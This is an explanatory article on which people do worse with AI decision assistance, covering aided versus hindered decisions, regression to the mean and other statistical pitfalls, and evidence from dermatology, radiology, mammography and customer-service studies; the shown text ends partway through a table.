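# Which users are made worse by AI assistance, and why

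## What does it mean to be made worse by AI assistance?

In AI assistance, a computer system suggests a diagnosis, marks part of an image, estimates a probability or drafts a text, and a person makes the final decision. In experiments so far, people have done better on average with this help than without it. But some people can do worse even when the average improves. "Worse" here means lower-quality decisions or work, such as more missed cancers, weaker legal memos or less accurate forecasts.

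*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical recent experiment in dermatology. It gave 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. For each question, physicians answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, an assistant that cites medical sources, and could change their own. CORA runs on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Mean accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same, and one got worse.

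With 16 questions, one changed answer moves a score by more than six points, so that single decline may be due to chance. But a much larger group shows a similar pattern. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a field study in which a generative AI assistant raised the productivity of 5,172 customer-support agents by 15% on average. Most of the gain went to the less experienced and less skilled agents. The most experienced gained less, and the quality of their work occasionally fell.

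Unassisted performance is how well a person does a task without the AI, and assisted performance is how well the same person does it with the AI on comparable cases. The treatment effect of the assistance is assisted minus unassisted performance, and a negative value means harm. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, calculates an average effect of about half a percentage point for 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays (90.61% with the AI minus 90.09% without it). With an average this close to zero, the AI could easily have helped some radiologists and harmed others.

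A harmed user is someone whose true average performance on a kind of case is lower with the AI than without it. The true average is the average over a very long run of such cases, not just the few in an experiment. The definition is specific to a kind of case because the same radiologist could gain on pneumonia and lose on rib fractures.

### Three claims that share one word

People who say that AI made someone worse may be making any of three claims, and the CORA experiment contains an instance of each.

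People who say that AI made users worse may mean that it caused some wrong decisions. CORA did cause some, since physicians changed 23 right answers to wrong ones after seeing its answer. That alone does not mean any physician was made worse, because one who got one more answer wrong but three more right is better off.

Being made worse by AI assistance may mean that a person does worse on average with it, which is the definition of a harmed user. The one physician whose score fell may be a harmed user.

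"Made worse" may also mean that the person and the AI together do worse than the AI would alone. The counts that Chanda and colleagues report imply that CORA's own answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians who saw those answers scored about five percentage points lower. A hospital might take this as a reason to reconsider how it divides work between physicians and the AI, but it isn't evidence that CORA made anyone worse, because the same physicians had scored far lower alone. A user can also be made worse even when the pair does better than the AI alone. For example, an expert might be right 95% of the time alone but 92% of the time with the help of an AI that is right 80% of the time.

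AI assistance can spoil some of a person's answers without making that person worse overall. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that the AI turned a right answer into a wrong one on 8.6% of questions with GPT-4o and 12.3% with Llama, and a wrong answer into a right one on 29% and 25%. None of the participants showed a credibly negative expected effect, but a moderately harmed user would be hard to detect, because many participants answered only three questions alone and the statistical model pulls estimates for people with little data towards the group's average. With so little data per person, Riedl and Weidmann make no claims about how any individual ranks.

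### Four outcomes for one decision

When a decision has a right answer, a person would get it right or wrong without the AI, and right or wrong with it, which makes four possible outcomes. The decision is aided if the person would get it wrong without the AI but gets it right with it, and hindered if the person would get it right without the AI but gets it wrong with it. In the other two outcomes, the AI doesn't change whether the decision is right.

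| Without the AI | With the AI | Outcome | Invented example (100 cases) | Chanda and colleagues (736 decisions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No change | 52 | 498 |
| Wrong | Right | Aided | 12 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | Hindered | 8 | 23 |
| Wrong | Wrong | No change | 28 | 105 |

Accuracy without the AI is the share of decisions that are right both ways plus the hindered share. Accuracy with the AI is the share right both ways plus the aided share. Subtract the first from the second and the common part drops out:

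**change in accuracy = P(aided) − P(hindered)**

where P stands for the share of all decisions. In the invented example the person gets 52 + 8 = 60 cases right alone and 52 + 12 = 64 right with the AI. The treatment effect is plus four points, even though the AI spoiled eight decisions. Now let the same person, still right on 60 cases alone, have 8 aided and 12 hindered decisions. Accuracy falls to 56%, and if that is the person's true long-run rate, this is a harmed user. The AI changed the correctness of 20 decisions in both versions, so the amount of changing reveals nothing about its direction. How the balance tips also depends on skill, since someone who is usually right alone has few errors to repair and many right answers to lose.

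By definition, the change in accuracy equals the share of decisions aided minus the share hindered. For the dermatologists, 14.9% of decisions were aided and 3.1% hindered, which gives the 11.8-point rise. In *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (Goddard, 2012), 26 British general practitioners worked through 520 simulated prescribing cases with advice that was right 70% of the time. The advice improved 13.1% of the decisions and turned 5.2% from right to wrong, so accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%.

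The identity cannot be used to work out the hindered share from the two accuracies alone. Suppose an experiment finds 60% accuracy in a group without AI and 64% in a group with it. The hindered share could be zero, with 4% of decisions aided. It could also be as high as 36%, if every error in the AI group fell on a case that the person would have got right alone and 40% of decisions were aided. In general, if accuracy is *a* without the AI and *b* with it, the hindered share lies between the larger of 0 and *a* − *b* and the smaller of *a* and 1 − *b*. *What's the Harm?* (2022), a paper on the statistics of treatments in general, derives limits of this type for the fraction of people whom a treatment affects negatively, using whatever researchers know about those people beforehand.

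Researchers can count the four outcomes directly if each person answers before seeing the advice and again afterwards. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and found that 20 used such a two-step procedure. Its drawback is that a doctor who has already committed to an answer may treat the advice differently from one who sees the AI's result from the start.

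### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

Overreliance means accepting wrong AI advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct AI advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behaviour, distinct from the feeling of trust that may lie behind it. They trace the two terms to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes two errors this can cause when doctors use clinical software: following a wrong recommendation (commission) and failing to act because the system raised no alert (omission).

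Overreliance is an unreliable measure of harm, because either can occur without the other. A doctor who would have been wrong anyway and accepts wrong advice has relied too much but is no less accurate. A decision can also be hindered when the advice is right. Of the 23 hindered decisions in the CORA experiment, where physicians gave up a right answer, six came when CORA was right and 17 when it was wrong. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that with GPT-4o, more than half of the harmful switches were on questions the model answered correctly when tested alone. They attribute these to friction in the interaction, though the model may also have answered less well in conversation than in the test.

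Underreliance mostly deprives people of a gain, since a person who keeps a wrong answer despite correct advice scores the same as they would have without it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on matters from skin cancer to faked videos, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of cases, the AI was right and the person's own judgment was wrong. People switched in 34% of these, so the advice aided about 7 decisions per hundred. In another 13%, the AI was wrong and the person was right. People gave way in 20% of these, so the advice hindered 2 or 3 decisions per hundred. These estimates are rough because the rates are averages over very different tasks, but people rejected good advice, in about 14 decisions per hundred, roughly five times as often as they gave way to bad advice. On these figures, a person working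 with an AI can do much worse than the AI alone mainly because they ignore it, even when the advice hinders few of their decisions.

### Worse than what?

Many experiments on automation bias compare people who receive wrong advice with people who receive correct advice, and accuracy is often much lower with wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated images alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

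This is strong evidence that an AI's errors spread to its users. It doesn't establish that the readers would have done better without AI, because every image in that comparison came with a suggestion. Twelve of the 40 test suggestions were wrong, and weighted at that rate, the two figures for inexperienced readers average about 62%. The suggestions helped these readers overall if they would have scored lower than that alone and harmed them if they would have scored higher, but comparing wrong with right advice can't show which is true.

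Showing that AI assistance makes people worse requires a baseline of people working without it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time alone and 50% of the time when they saw inaccurate AI predictions. The inaccurate predictions therefore led clinicians to make some wrong decisions that they would have got right alone. However, this comparison covers only cases where the AI was wrong, and its average effect on clinicians in ordinary use would also depend on how often it is right.

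An older experiment that Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed measured both the loss when the AI is wrong and the gain when it is right. Its 1,621 participants judged the tone of book and beer reviews or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, either alone or with a fixed AI that displayed its answer and its confidence. The AI got 23 items wrong across the three tasks, and people with the AI did worse than people alone on every one of them. On the logic questions, the AI lowered accuracy by 14.2 percentage points where it was wrong and raised it by 24.7 points where it was right. Since it was right on 13 of the 20 questions, overall accuracy rose from 58.2% to 69.3%. If people had kept responding in the same way, the AI would have had to be wrong on nearly two thirds of the questions before average accuracy fell below that of people alone.

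### What the pooled averages contain

The best-known meta-analysis of such experiments is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). It covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The effect sizes are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, a medium to large effect) but worse than whichever was better in each experiment, the person alone or the AI alone (g = −0.23).

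The second number can record a loss even when AI helps people, so it does not show that AI makes them worse. In one experiment in the collection, people spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone, the AI scored 73%, and the two together scored 69%. The people gained 14 points, but the result counts as a loss because the combination scored four points below the AI. With pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI again scored 73%, and the combination beat both with 90%. Across the collection, combinations also beat both members where people alone did better than the AI (g = 0.46) and trailed the AI where it did better than people (g = −0.54).

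Most of those systems predate chatbots. The same three researchers have since built a meta-analysis of generative AI in which AI agents find the papers and extract the numbers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*; results as of October 2026). It covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier collection. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), though this figure may be somewhat too high because the smaller experiments reported larger gains. In the 171 effect sizes where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person and the AI (g = −0.35). This is the same pattern as with the older systems. The new data also hint at who is at risk, since assistance raised performance by a wide margin where the AI was stronger than the person, but not where the person was stronger.

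That still describes differences between experiments, as does the very large variation that both analyses report, over 90% of which chance does not explain. Neither figure measures how people within one experiment differ. Each effect size is based on a group mean, and a mean gain of six points could come from all 100 members gaining six points or from 80 gaining ten and 20 losing ten. *What's the Harm?* points out that even a mean effect of zero is compatible with a sizable group of people who do worse. Pooling more experiments makes the mean more precise but does not identify the 20 people who lose points. Identifying them requires estimating each person's accuracy both with and without the AI.

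## How can a study tell a harmed user from an unlucky one?

A score on a few dozen cases depends partly on luck, so some people will score lower with the AI even though it doesn't affect them. A study that tests each person with and without the AI therefore can't identify the harmed users just by listing everyone who scored lower with it.

Suppose the AI neither helps nor harms a person, whose true accuracy is 75% with or without it, and an experiment gives them 30 cases in each condition. A score on 30 cases has a standard deviation (a measure of how far scores typically fall from the true value) of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 30), or 7.9 percentage points. The measured treatment effect is the difference between two such scores and includes the chance error in both, so its standard deviation is √2 × 7.9, or about 11 points. Among 100 people like this, about 44 will score lower with the AI by chance.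 About a third will appear to lose more than 5 points, and about 15 more than 10.

Even when an AI helps everyone, some people will score lower with it by chance. If it raises everyone's expected score from 75% to 80%, about 27 people in 100 will still score lower with it. Testing each person on more cases reduces this noise slowly, because the standard deviation of the difference between their two scores shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases. With 300 cases in each condition, it would still be 3.5 points, and few experiments give each person that many cases.

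### Why the best scorers seem to lose

Luck can also make it look as if AI harms experts and helps novices in a study of AI assistance. People with the highest scores are partly skilled and partly lucky, and only the skill carries over to the next test. They therefore tend to score closer to the average next time, and the lowest scorers tend to rise, an effect called regression to the mean.

The invented scores below come from a large group whose true accuracy averages 75%, with a standard deviation of 5 points between people. The AI has no effect on anyone. Each person judges two sets of 30 cases without the AI and one set of 30 with it, and the researchers rank everyone by their score on the first unaided set.

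| Rank on first set | First set, no AI | Second set, no AI | Third set, with AI | Apparent effect (third minus first) | Apparent effect (third minus second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top third | 85% | 78% | 78% | −7 | 0 |
| Middle third | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom third | 65% | 72% | 72% | +7 | 0 |

Subtracting scores on the first set from scores on the third makes the top third of people appear to lose seven points. This group includes people who were lucky on the first set, and the subtraction uses those same lucky scores as the baseline. Scores on the second set are a clean baseline because they didn't affect anyone's rank. This method, called split sampling, uses one set of cases to measure skill and another to measure the effect of the AI. It removes the false effect but keeps the real differences in skill, so the top third still beats the bottom third by six points. In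 a large study of radiologists reading chest X-rays, an apparent link between skill and benefit disappeared under split sampling. An experiment on law school exams is vulnerable to the same false effect.

A related bias can arise even when each person works in only one condition. *Endogenous Stratification in Randomized Experiments* (Abadie, Chingos and West, 2018) examines studies that use people's background traits to predict how they would do without a treatment, then group them by that prediction. If researchers build the prediction formula from the untreated group's results, the formula partly fits that group's luck. Untreated people with low predictions are then more likely to have been unlucky, so treated people with the same predictions look better by comparison. Among people with high predictions, the bias makes treated people look worse, which can be mistaken for harm. One fix is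 to leave each person out of the formula that predicts their own score.

### A large field experiment with this problem

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI in Action* that an AI assistant harmed the best workers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The company randomly chose 2,895 of 5,940 fairly new customer-service agents to receive an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Access raised customer ratings by an average of 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Ni and colleagues divided the agents into fifths by their average rating in the four weeks before the experiment, and estimated that access raised ratings by 0.81 points in the bottom fifth and lowered them by 0.28 points in the top fifth.

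Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. Customers left about 37 ratings per agent in those four weeks, and single ratings vary so much (a standard deviation of 1.8 points) that luck alone moves an agent's average by about 0.3 points. With random assignment, lucky agents without the assistant should fall back as far as lucky agents with it, so comparing the two groups within the top fifth would remove the effect of luck. But the model that Ni and colleagues report adjusts for each agent and each day, with no separate trend for each fifth. It therefore compares the top agents who had the assistant with a trend shared by all agents, and counts their return towards the average as an effect of the AI.

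Ni and colleagues have other evidence for a real loss. Among top agents, who handled several customers at once, using the assistant was associated with longer absences from each chat and with more customers coming back within ten minutes with the same problem. However, before the experiment, chats with longer absences also tended to get lower ratings and more repeat contacts. Agents picked for unusually high ratings had therefore probably also had a run of unusually short absences, which would have lengthened again without any AI. The assistant may have harmed the top agents, but to find out, we would need to compare their ratings with those of top agents who didn't have it.

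Sorting people by something other than a test score keeps a study from mistaking regression to the mean for an effect of AI. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) compares people with more and less education in a randomised experiment and finds that the less educated gained more from AI. Luck on the day of the experiment can't change anyone's education, so regression to the mean doesn't explain that result.

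### How much of the variation is real?

Split sampling corrects a comparison between types of user. Estimating how much individuals differ requires another method, called shrinkage or empirical Bayes. This method moves each person's measured effect towards the group average, and moves it further when the measurements are noisier.

Suppose 100 people each judge 30 cases with the AI and 30 without, and their measured effects average +2 points with a standard deviation of 12. Luck alone would give a standard deviation of about 11.2. Variances (squared standard deviations) add up, so the variance of the true effects is roughly 144 − 125 = 19, which is a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Only 19/144, or 13%, of the visible variation is real. The corrected estimate for each person is:

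**estimated effect = group average + 0.13 × (measured effect − group average)**

Someone who scored 18 points lower with the AI is 20 points below the group's average effect of +2. The formula keeps 13% of that distance, which puts the person's estimated effect at about −0.6 points. If the true effects follow a bell curve, there is about a 56% chance that this person is a harmed user, and about 32 of the 100 people are harmed users. A study can therefore provide good evidence that harm is common in a group without being able to identify the people harmed.

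These figures are uncertain because, with 100 people, the estimate of 19 for the true variance has a standard error of about 20. The data would also fit a group in which the AI affects everyone equally. Shrinkage can also hide harm. If the AI badly harmed three people and had no effect on the other 97, a bell curve would not fit the effects, and the method would pull those three too far towards the average.

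Noise can also hide a real link between skill and harm. In the invented group in the table above, only about 29% of the variation in 30-case scores reflects true differences in skill. Suppose the AI helps skilled people less, with the benefit falling by 5 points for each extra 10 points of true accuracy. Even with split sampling, the benefit would seem to fall by only 1.4 points for each extra 10 points on the 30-case scores. This flattening is called attenuation bias. Researchers can correct it by dividing the measured slope by the reliable share of the variation, here 0.29, but the correction also more than triples the margin of error. A study may therefore find no significant link between skill and benefit because it measured skill too imprecisely.

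### Ceilings and subgroups

People who are nearly always right have little room to improve. An AI that removes one error in five adds 8 points for someone who is right 60% of the time, but only 1 point for an expert who is right 95% of the time. The expert still benefits, and the smaller gain reflects the accuracy scale as much as the expert.

A ceiling on scores can also make users seem to get worse. Someone whose true accuracy is 95% has a 21% chance of a perfect score on 30 cases. If researchers select such people after they get perfect scores and give them another 30 cases with an AI that has no effect, about 79% will score lower and none can score higher. Harder cases reduce this problem because they leave everyone room to score higher or lower.

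The more types of user a study tests, the more likely at least one will appear harmed by chance. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, an AI with no effect will appear to harm a given group 2.5% of the time and to help it another 2.5%. Across 20 independent groups, the chance that at least one appears significantly harmed is about 40%. Researchers can guard against this by naming the groups before they see the data and using a stricter threshold when there are many. They also need to test the difference between groups directly. A significant gain among novices and no significant gain among experts doesn't establish that the AI affects them differently, because the expert group may be smaller.

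### What each design can reveal

How much a study can learn about individuals depends on which cases each person sees in each condition.

| Design | What each person does | What it can estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | Works only with the AI or only without it | The average effect, overall and for types of user fixed beforehand | Gives no measured effect for any one person |
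| Crossover | Works on some cases with the AI and on others without it | An effect for each person, with a lot of noise | One set of cases may be easier, and people may learn or tire between conditions |
| Same cases read twice | Judges each case once with the AI and once without it | An effect for each person with less noise, and which answers differed | People may remember cases, and they are inconsistent anyway |

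Comparing separate groups, one with the AI and one without, suits long trials in real workplaces, where people can't easily switch the AI on and off or forget what they learned from it. If a type of user defined before the trial does worse on average with the AI than without it, at least some users of that type are harmed users, though the trial can't identify which ones.

A crossover study compares each person with their own baseline, but the measured difference has the 11-point noise worked out earlier. Using the same cases in both conditions reduces that noise, because the mix of easy and hard cases stays the same. Suppose a person always gets 15 of the 30 cases right and has a 50% chance on each of the other 15. Their true accuracy is again 75%, but the standard deviation of the difference drops from about 11 points to 9.

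The coin-flip cases distort counts of individual answers. Even if the AI does nothing, this person will on average be right without it and wrong with it on 12.5% of the cases, and the reverse on another 12.5%. The difference between the two shares is still a fair estimate of the AI's net effect, but neither share measures how many answers the AI changed. Researchers could measure how often people change their minds unprompted by having them read some cases twice without AI. The two-step procedure described earlier largely avoids this problem.

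Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed an experiment in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms in random order, once alone and once with computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. The original researchers had found no significant average effect. Povyakalo and colleagues found that the six most skilled readers caught 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 more difficult cancers with CAD than without it, a net loss of about 13 correct decisions out of 90.

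The researchers call their analysis exploratory, and they defined the "most skilled" readers and the "difficult" cancers after fitting a model to the same data. They also measured skill on the unassisted readings that served as the baseline, so a reader who happened to catch several difficult cancers alone would both rank higher and appear to lose more with CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that regression to the mean mattered much, because readers' skill scores were not significantly correlated with the share of cancers they caught alone. This is weak evidence, because a p-value of 0.08 with 50 readers hardly rules out a correlation, and the skill score is itself calculated by subtracting the share of healthy cases wrongly recalled from the share of cancers caught.

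Regression to the mean could have inflated the measured loss through the choice of readers, but the choice of difficult cancers should have reduced it. Cancers that many readers missed partly by bad luck would be caught more often at another reading, with or without CAD.

### Limits on the share of hindered decisions

In a trial with separate groups, nobody makes the same decision both with and without the AI. The trial yields only two accuracies, which limit the hindered share without fixing it, as in the earlier example with 60% and 64%. With p₀ for accuracy without the AI and p₁ for accuracy with it, the limits are:

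**max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share of decisions hindered ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)**

If accuracy is 70% without the AI and 75% with it, the hindered share lies anywhere from 0 to 25%.

A bigger trial wouldn't narrow that range. *What's the Harm?* proves that even unlimited data can't determine the exact share, except in special situations, such as when everyone in one condition succeeds. Knowing more about the cases does narrow it. Suppose one third of the cases in this trial are hard and two thirds are easy, and that accuracy rises from 30% to 55% on the hard ones but falls from 90% to 85% on the easy ones. The overall figures are still 70% and 75%. But the share of decisions the AI hindered must now be between 0 and 30% for the hard cases and between 5% and 15% for the easy ones, or between 3.3% and 20% overall. So the AI must have hindered some decisions, even though average accuracy rose.

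*What's the Harm?* applies this method to a French experiment on help for unemployed people. Judging by outcomes alone, switching people from standard benefits to job counselling could have harmed nobody. When the analysis included what the researchers already knew about participants, the lower limit on the share harmed rose above zero. Some people must therefore have failed to find a job they would have found under the standard programme, though the method can't identify them.

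Assumptions about how people respond to the AI can narrow the range further. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that give a person a shortlist of possible answers and require them to choose from it. If the shortlist omits the right answer, anyone who would have chosen that answer without help will be wrong. The paper's stronger assumption is that anyone who would have found the right answer without help will also choose it from a shortlist that contains it. Under this assumption, the hindered share is the share of cases that people get right without help and for which the shortlist omits the right answer. Researchers can calculate this from unassisted answers, before anyone uses the system.

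No experiment can check this assumption, because it compares what one person would do at one moment under two conditions. An experiment can check a weaker version, which is that removing wrong options from the list never lowers people's chance of choosing the right one. But the weaker version gives only a range for the hindered share, and the upper end adds every case that people get wrong alone and for which the shortlist contains the answer. Suppose people are right alone on 70 cases in 100, and the shortlist omits the answer on 4 of those but contains it on 24 of the other 30. The hindered share is 4% under the stronger assumption and anywhere from 4% to 28% under the weaker one. Straitouri and colleagues also find, in data from two experiments, that settings that give higher accuracy can hinder more decisions.

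### A checklist for claims of harm

New claims about who loses from AI appear regularly. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, report an experiment in which people studied a technical subject with either traditional materials or an LLM. The LLM raised performance on average, and neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained. But people low in "AI Interaction Competence", the ability to draw out, filter and verify a model's answers, gained little or even lost. The weight of such a finding depends on how the researchers measured competence. If they judge it from the same work that they score for performance, anyone who does badly with the AI will look bad at using it. The following questions apply to this claim and to others like it:

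1. Did the study include a baseline without the AI for this type of user?
2. Did the researchers define the type before they saw the results, using a trait or score separate from the ones that measure the effect?
3. Did these users do worse with the AI than without it, or did they only gain less than others?
4. How many cases did each person judge, and how large a loss would luck alone produce with that number?
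5. How many types of user did the researchers test, and did they test the difference between types directly?
6. Has the loss appeared again with new people and new cases?

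## Which readers of medical images did worse with AI?

Medical images are well suited to studying whether AI makes people worse at a task, because the same person can read the same image with and without it. Experiments provide good evidence that AI makes readers less accurate on many of the cases it gets wrong. The evidence that it makes a particular type of reader worse is weaker, and studies disagree on whether experts or beginners are more at risk.

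Most of these experiments measure sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that a reader flags, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that a reader clears. AI often raises one and lowers the other, so a reader who loses specificity may still do better overall.

### The most skilled readers and the hardest cancers

The mammography experiment that Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed tested a CAD program that US regulators had approved in 1998. Fifty readers (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians) examined every film both with and without CAD. Of the 180 films, 60 showed cancer, and the original screening had missed 20 of those cancers. Taylor and colleagues, who ran the experiment, found no average effect and no evidence that CAD affected more and less able readers differently.

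Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that the average hid gains and losses. They scored each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They scored each reader's skill as the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy films recalled, so someone who recalled 80% of cancers and 20% of healthy films would get 0.6. They then modelled a given reader's chance of catching a given cancer with and without CAD, and took the difference as the effect of CAD.

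In the model, CAD appeared to help moderately skilled readers with fairly easy cancers and hinder the best readers with harder ones. Counts of actual decisions showed the same pattern. With CAD, the 44 less skilled readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), or about 32 more correct decisions across the whole group. The six most skilled readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder cancers (3.4 to 25.7), or about two fewer cancers each. The estimate of their loss is much less precise.

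One possible reason is that readers took a missing mark as a sign that the film was clear. The program marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the harder ones. In two follow-up experiments with many cancers that CAD had failed to mark, radiologists caught significantly fewer cancers with it than without it. But when Povyakalo and colleagues examined the unmarked cancers separately in the reanalysis, the six skilled readers showed no significant loss on them.

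The way the researchers formed the groups is a bigger weakness. They chose the cutoff that seemed, on a plot of the estimated effects, to best separate readers who did worse with AI from those who did better. This probably makes the difference between the groups larger than it would be among new readers. Regression to the mean is the other concern. The researchers reply that skill and sensitivity were not significantly correlated, but this is weak evidence against it.

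Without CAD, the six caught 40.4% of the 15 harder cancers, compared with 29.3% for the other 44 readers. Povyakalo and colleagues did not find this gap statistically significant, so some or all of it may be luck. If it was all luck, the six should fall to the average for all 50 readers, 30.6%, when they read the films again, a drop of 9.8 points without any effect from CAD. If half of their lead was luck, the drop would be about five points.

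Regression to the mean could therefore explain between a third and two thirds of the 14.5-point loss, and the confidence interval is wide enough for chance to explain the rest. The choice of difficult cancers offsets this only slightly, because each cancer's difficulty score is based on about 50 readings. The reanalysis is a good reason to look for the same pattern in new data, but it only weakly supports the researchers' stronger conclusion that real gains and losses cancelled out in the original experiment.

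### A search for predictors among 140 radiologists

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for readers who did worse with AI among a much larger group of 140 radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients and, for each X-ray, estimated the probability of each of 15 findings, such as pneumonia or a broken rib, on a scale from 0 to 100. Of the radiologists, 107 each read 30 X-rays with an AI's estimates and 30 others without them, and the other 33 each read 60 X-rays both with and without them.

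The study treated the average estimate of five experienced chest radiologists as the truth. Each participating radiologist's error was the distance between their estimate and that average, and the treatment effect was the number of points by which the AI reduced the error.

The average effect was close to zero, at 0.05 points (−0.18 to 0.29). After shrinkage to remove chance variation, estimates for individual radiologists ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. These effects are modest compared with the radiologists' errors without AI, which ranged from 6 to 14 points. The effects were larger for the most general judgment, whether the X-ray was abnormal at all, ranging from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better. On average, the AI made the group worse by 1.3 points on that judgment and by 2.8 points on edema (fluid in the lungs).

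The main risk from AI was probably more false alarms. Its estimated effect on sensitivity was positive for every radiologist, from 1.9 to 11.8 percentage points, while its effect on specificity ranged from −4.0 to +3.1 points.

Yu and colleagues then tested whether anything about the radiologists predicted who would gain or lose. A perfect predictor would have divided them into one half that lost 0.36 points on average and another that gained 0.47. The characteristics that the researchers could measure came nowhere near this:

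| Characteristic | Average effect with it | Average effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| More than six years' experience | 0.00 | +0.20 |
| Specialist in chest radiology | +0.12 | +0.07 |
| Previous experience with AI tools | +0.14 | −0.06 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. A model combining all three characteristics did no better, and the radiologists it identified as likely to gain more actually gained slightly less than the rest.

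Skill without the AI didn't predict the effect either. With split sampling, each extra point of unassisted error went with an extra gain of 0.08 points (−0.10 to 0.25). Yu and colleagues then repeated the analysis without split sampling, using the same cases to measure both skill and benefit. The coefficient rose to 0.357 and was highly significant, which would have looked like proof that AI helps weak radiologists most. For broken shoulders, the false coefficient reached 5.6. If that were real, radiologists who were less accurate alone would have overtaken the more accurate ones when using the AI.

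The correct analysis does not rule out a modest link between a radiologist's error and their gain from the AI. At the upper end of its confidence interval, a radiologist with two points more error would gain half a point more, which is sizable when most individual effects are below one point.

One exception was the judgment of whether the X-ray was abnormal, where more accurate radiologists lost more from using the AI than less accurate ones did. The link remained significant after correcting for the 15 findings tested (adjusted p = 0.038). On the fitted line, a radiologist with an unassisted error of 20 would lose about three points with the AI, and one with an error of 40 would lose almost nothing. The AI was also weakest on this judgment, overestimating the probability by more than 40 points in 62% of readings. A poor AI may therefore harm skilled readers most, as the mammography reanalysis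 also suggested, though this is one result out of 15.

### How wrong the AI was

The AI's accuracy on a case predicted the effect of AI assistance much better than anything about the radiologist. Yu and colleagues grouped about 215,000 judgments by how far the AI's estimate was from the truth. In the table, a positive number means radiologists were more accurate with the AI.

| AI's distance from the truth | Share of judgments | Average effect | Effect when AI was too low | Effect when AI was too high |
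|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 points | 81.9% | +0.7 | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| 20 to 40 points | 11.1% | −1.5 | +2.7 | −2.9 |
| 40 to 60 points | 5.0% | −3.6 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 60 to 80 points | 1.9% | −6.6 | −3.6 (could be chance) | −7.0 |
| Over 80 points | 0.2% | −16.8 | No cases | −16.8 |

The overall average was so close to zero because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Judgments on which the AI was within 20 points of the truth added about 0.56 points to the average, and the rest took away about 0.50. Nearly all of that loss came from estimates that were 20 to 80 points off. The worst estimates did the most harm per case but were so rare that they took away only 0.03 points. All 371 of them were overestimates, 316 about whether the X-ray was abnormal and 55 about edema.

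The direction of the AI's error also mattered. Radiologists became 2.9 points less accurate when the AI's estimate was 20 to 40 points too high, but 2.7 points more accurate when it was too low by the same amount. Radiologists working alone may have overestimated these probabilities, in which case a low estimate from the AI would have brought them closer to the correct value.

Yu and colleagues warn against treating these patterns as an account of how radiologists respond to AI. The X-rays on which the AI was badly wrong may differ from the others in many ways, including how likely the disease was and what radiologists would have thought without help. Radiologists also saw all 15 estimates at once, so a wrong figure for one finding could have affected their judgment of another. The losses are good evidence of harm because the experiment randomized which readings came with AI. It is less clear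 that the size of the AI's error caused the differences between the rows.

### Mammograms with planted errors

Researchers can separate the effect of wrong advice from the difficulty of the case by planting the errors themselves. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, the experiment described earlier. Radiologists saw suggested ratings on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

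| Radiologists | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong | Implied total for the 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
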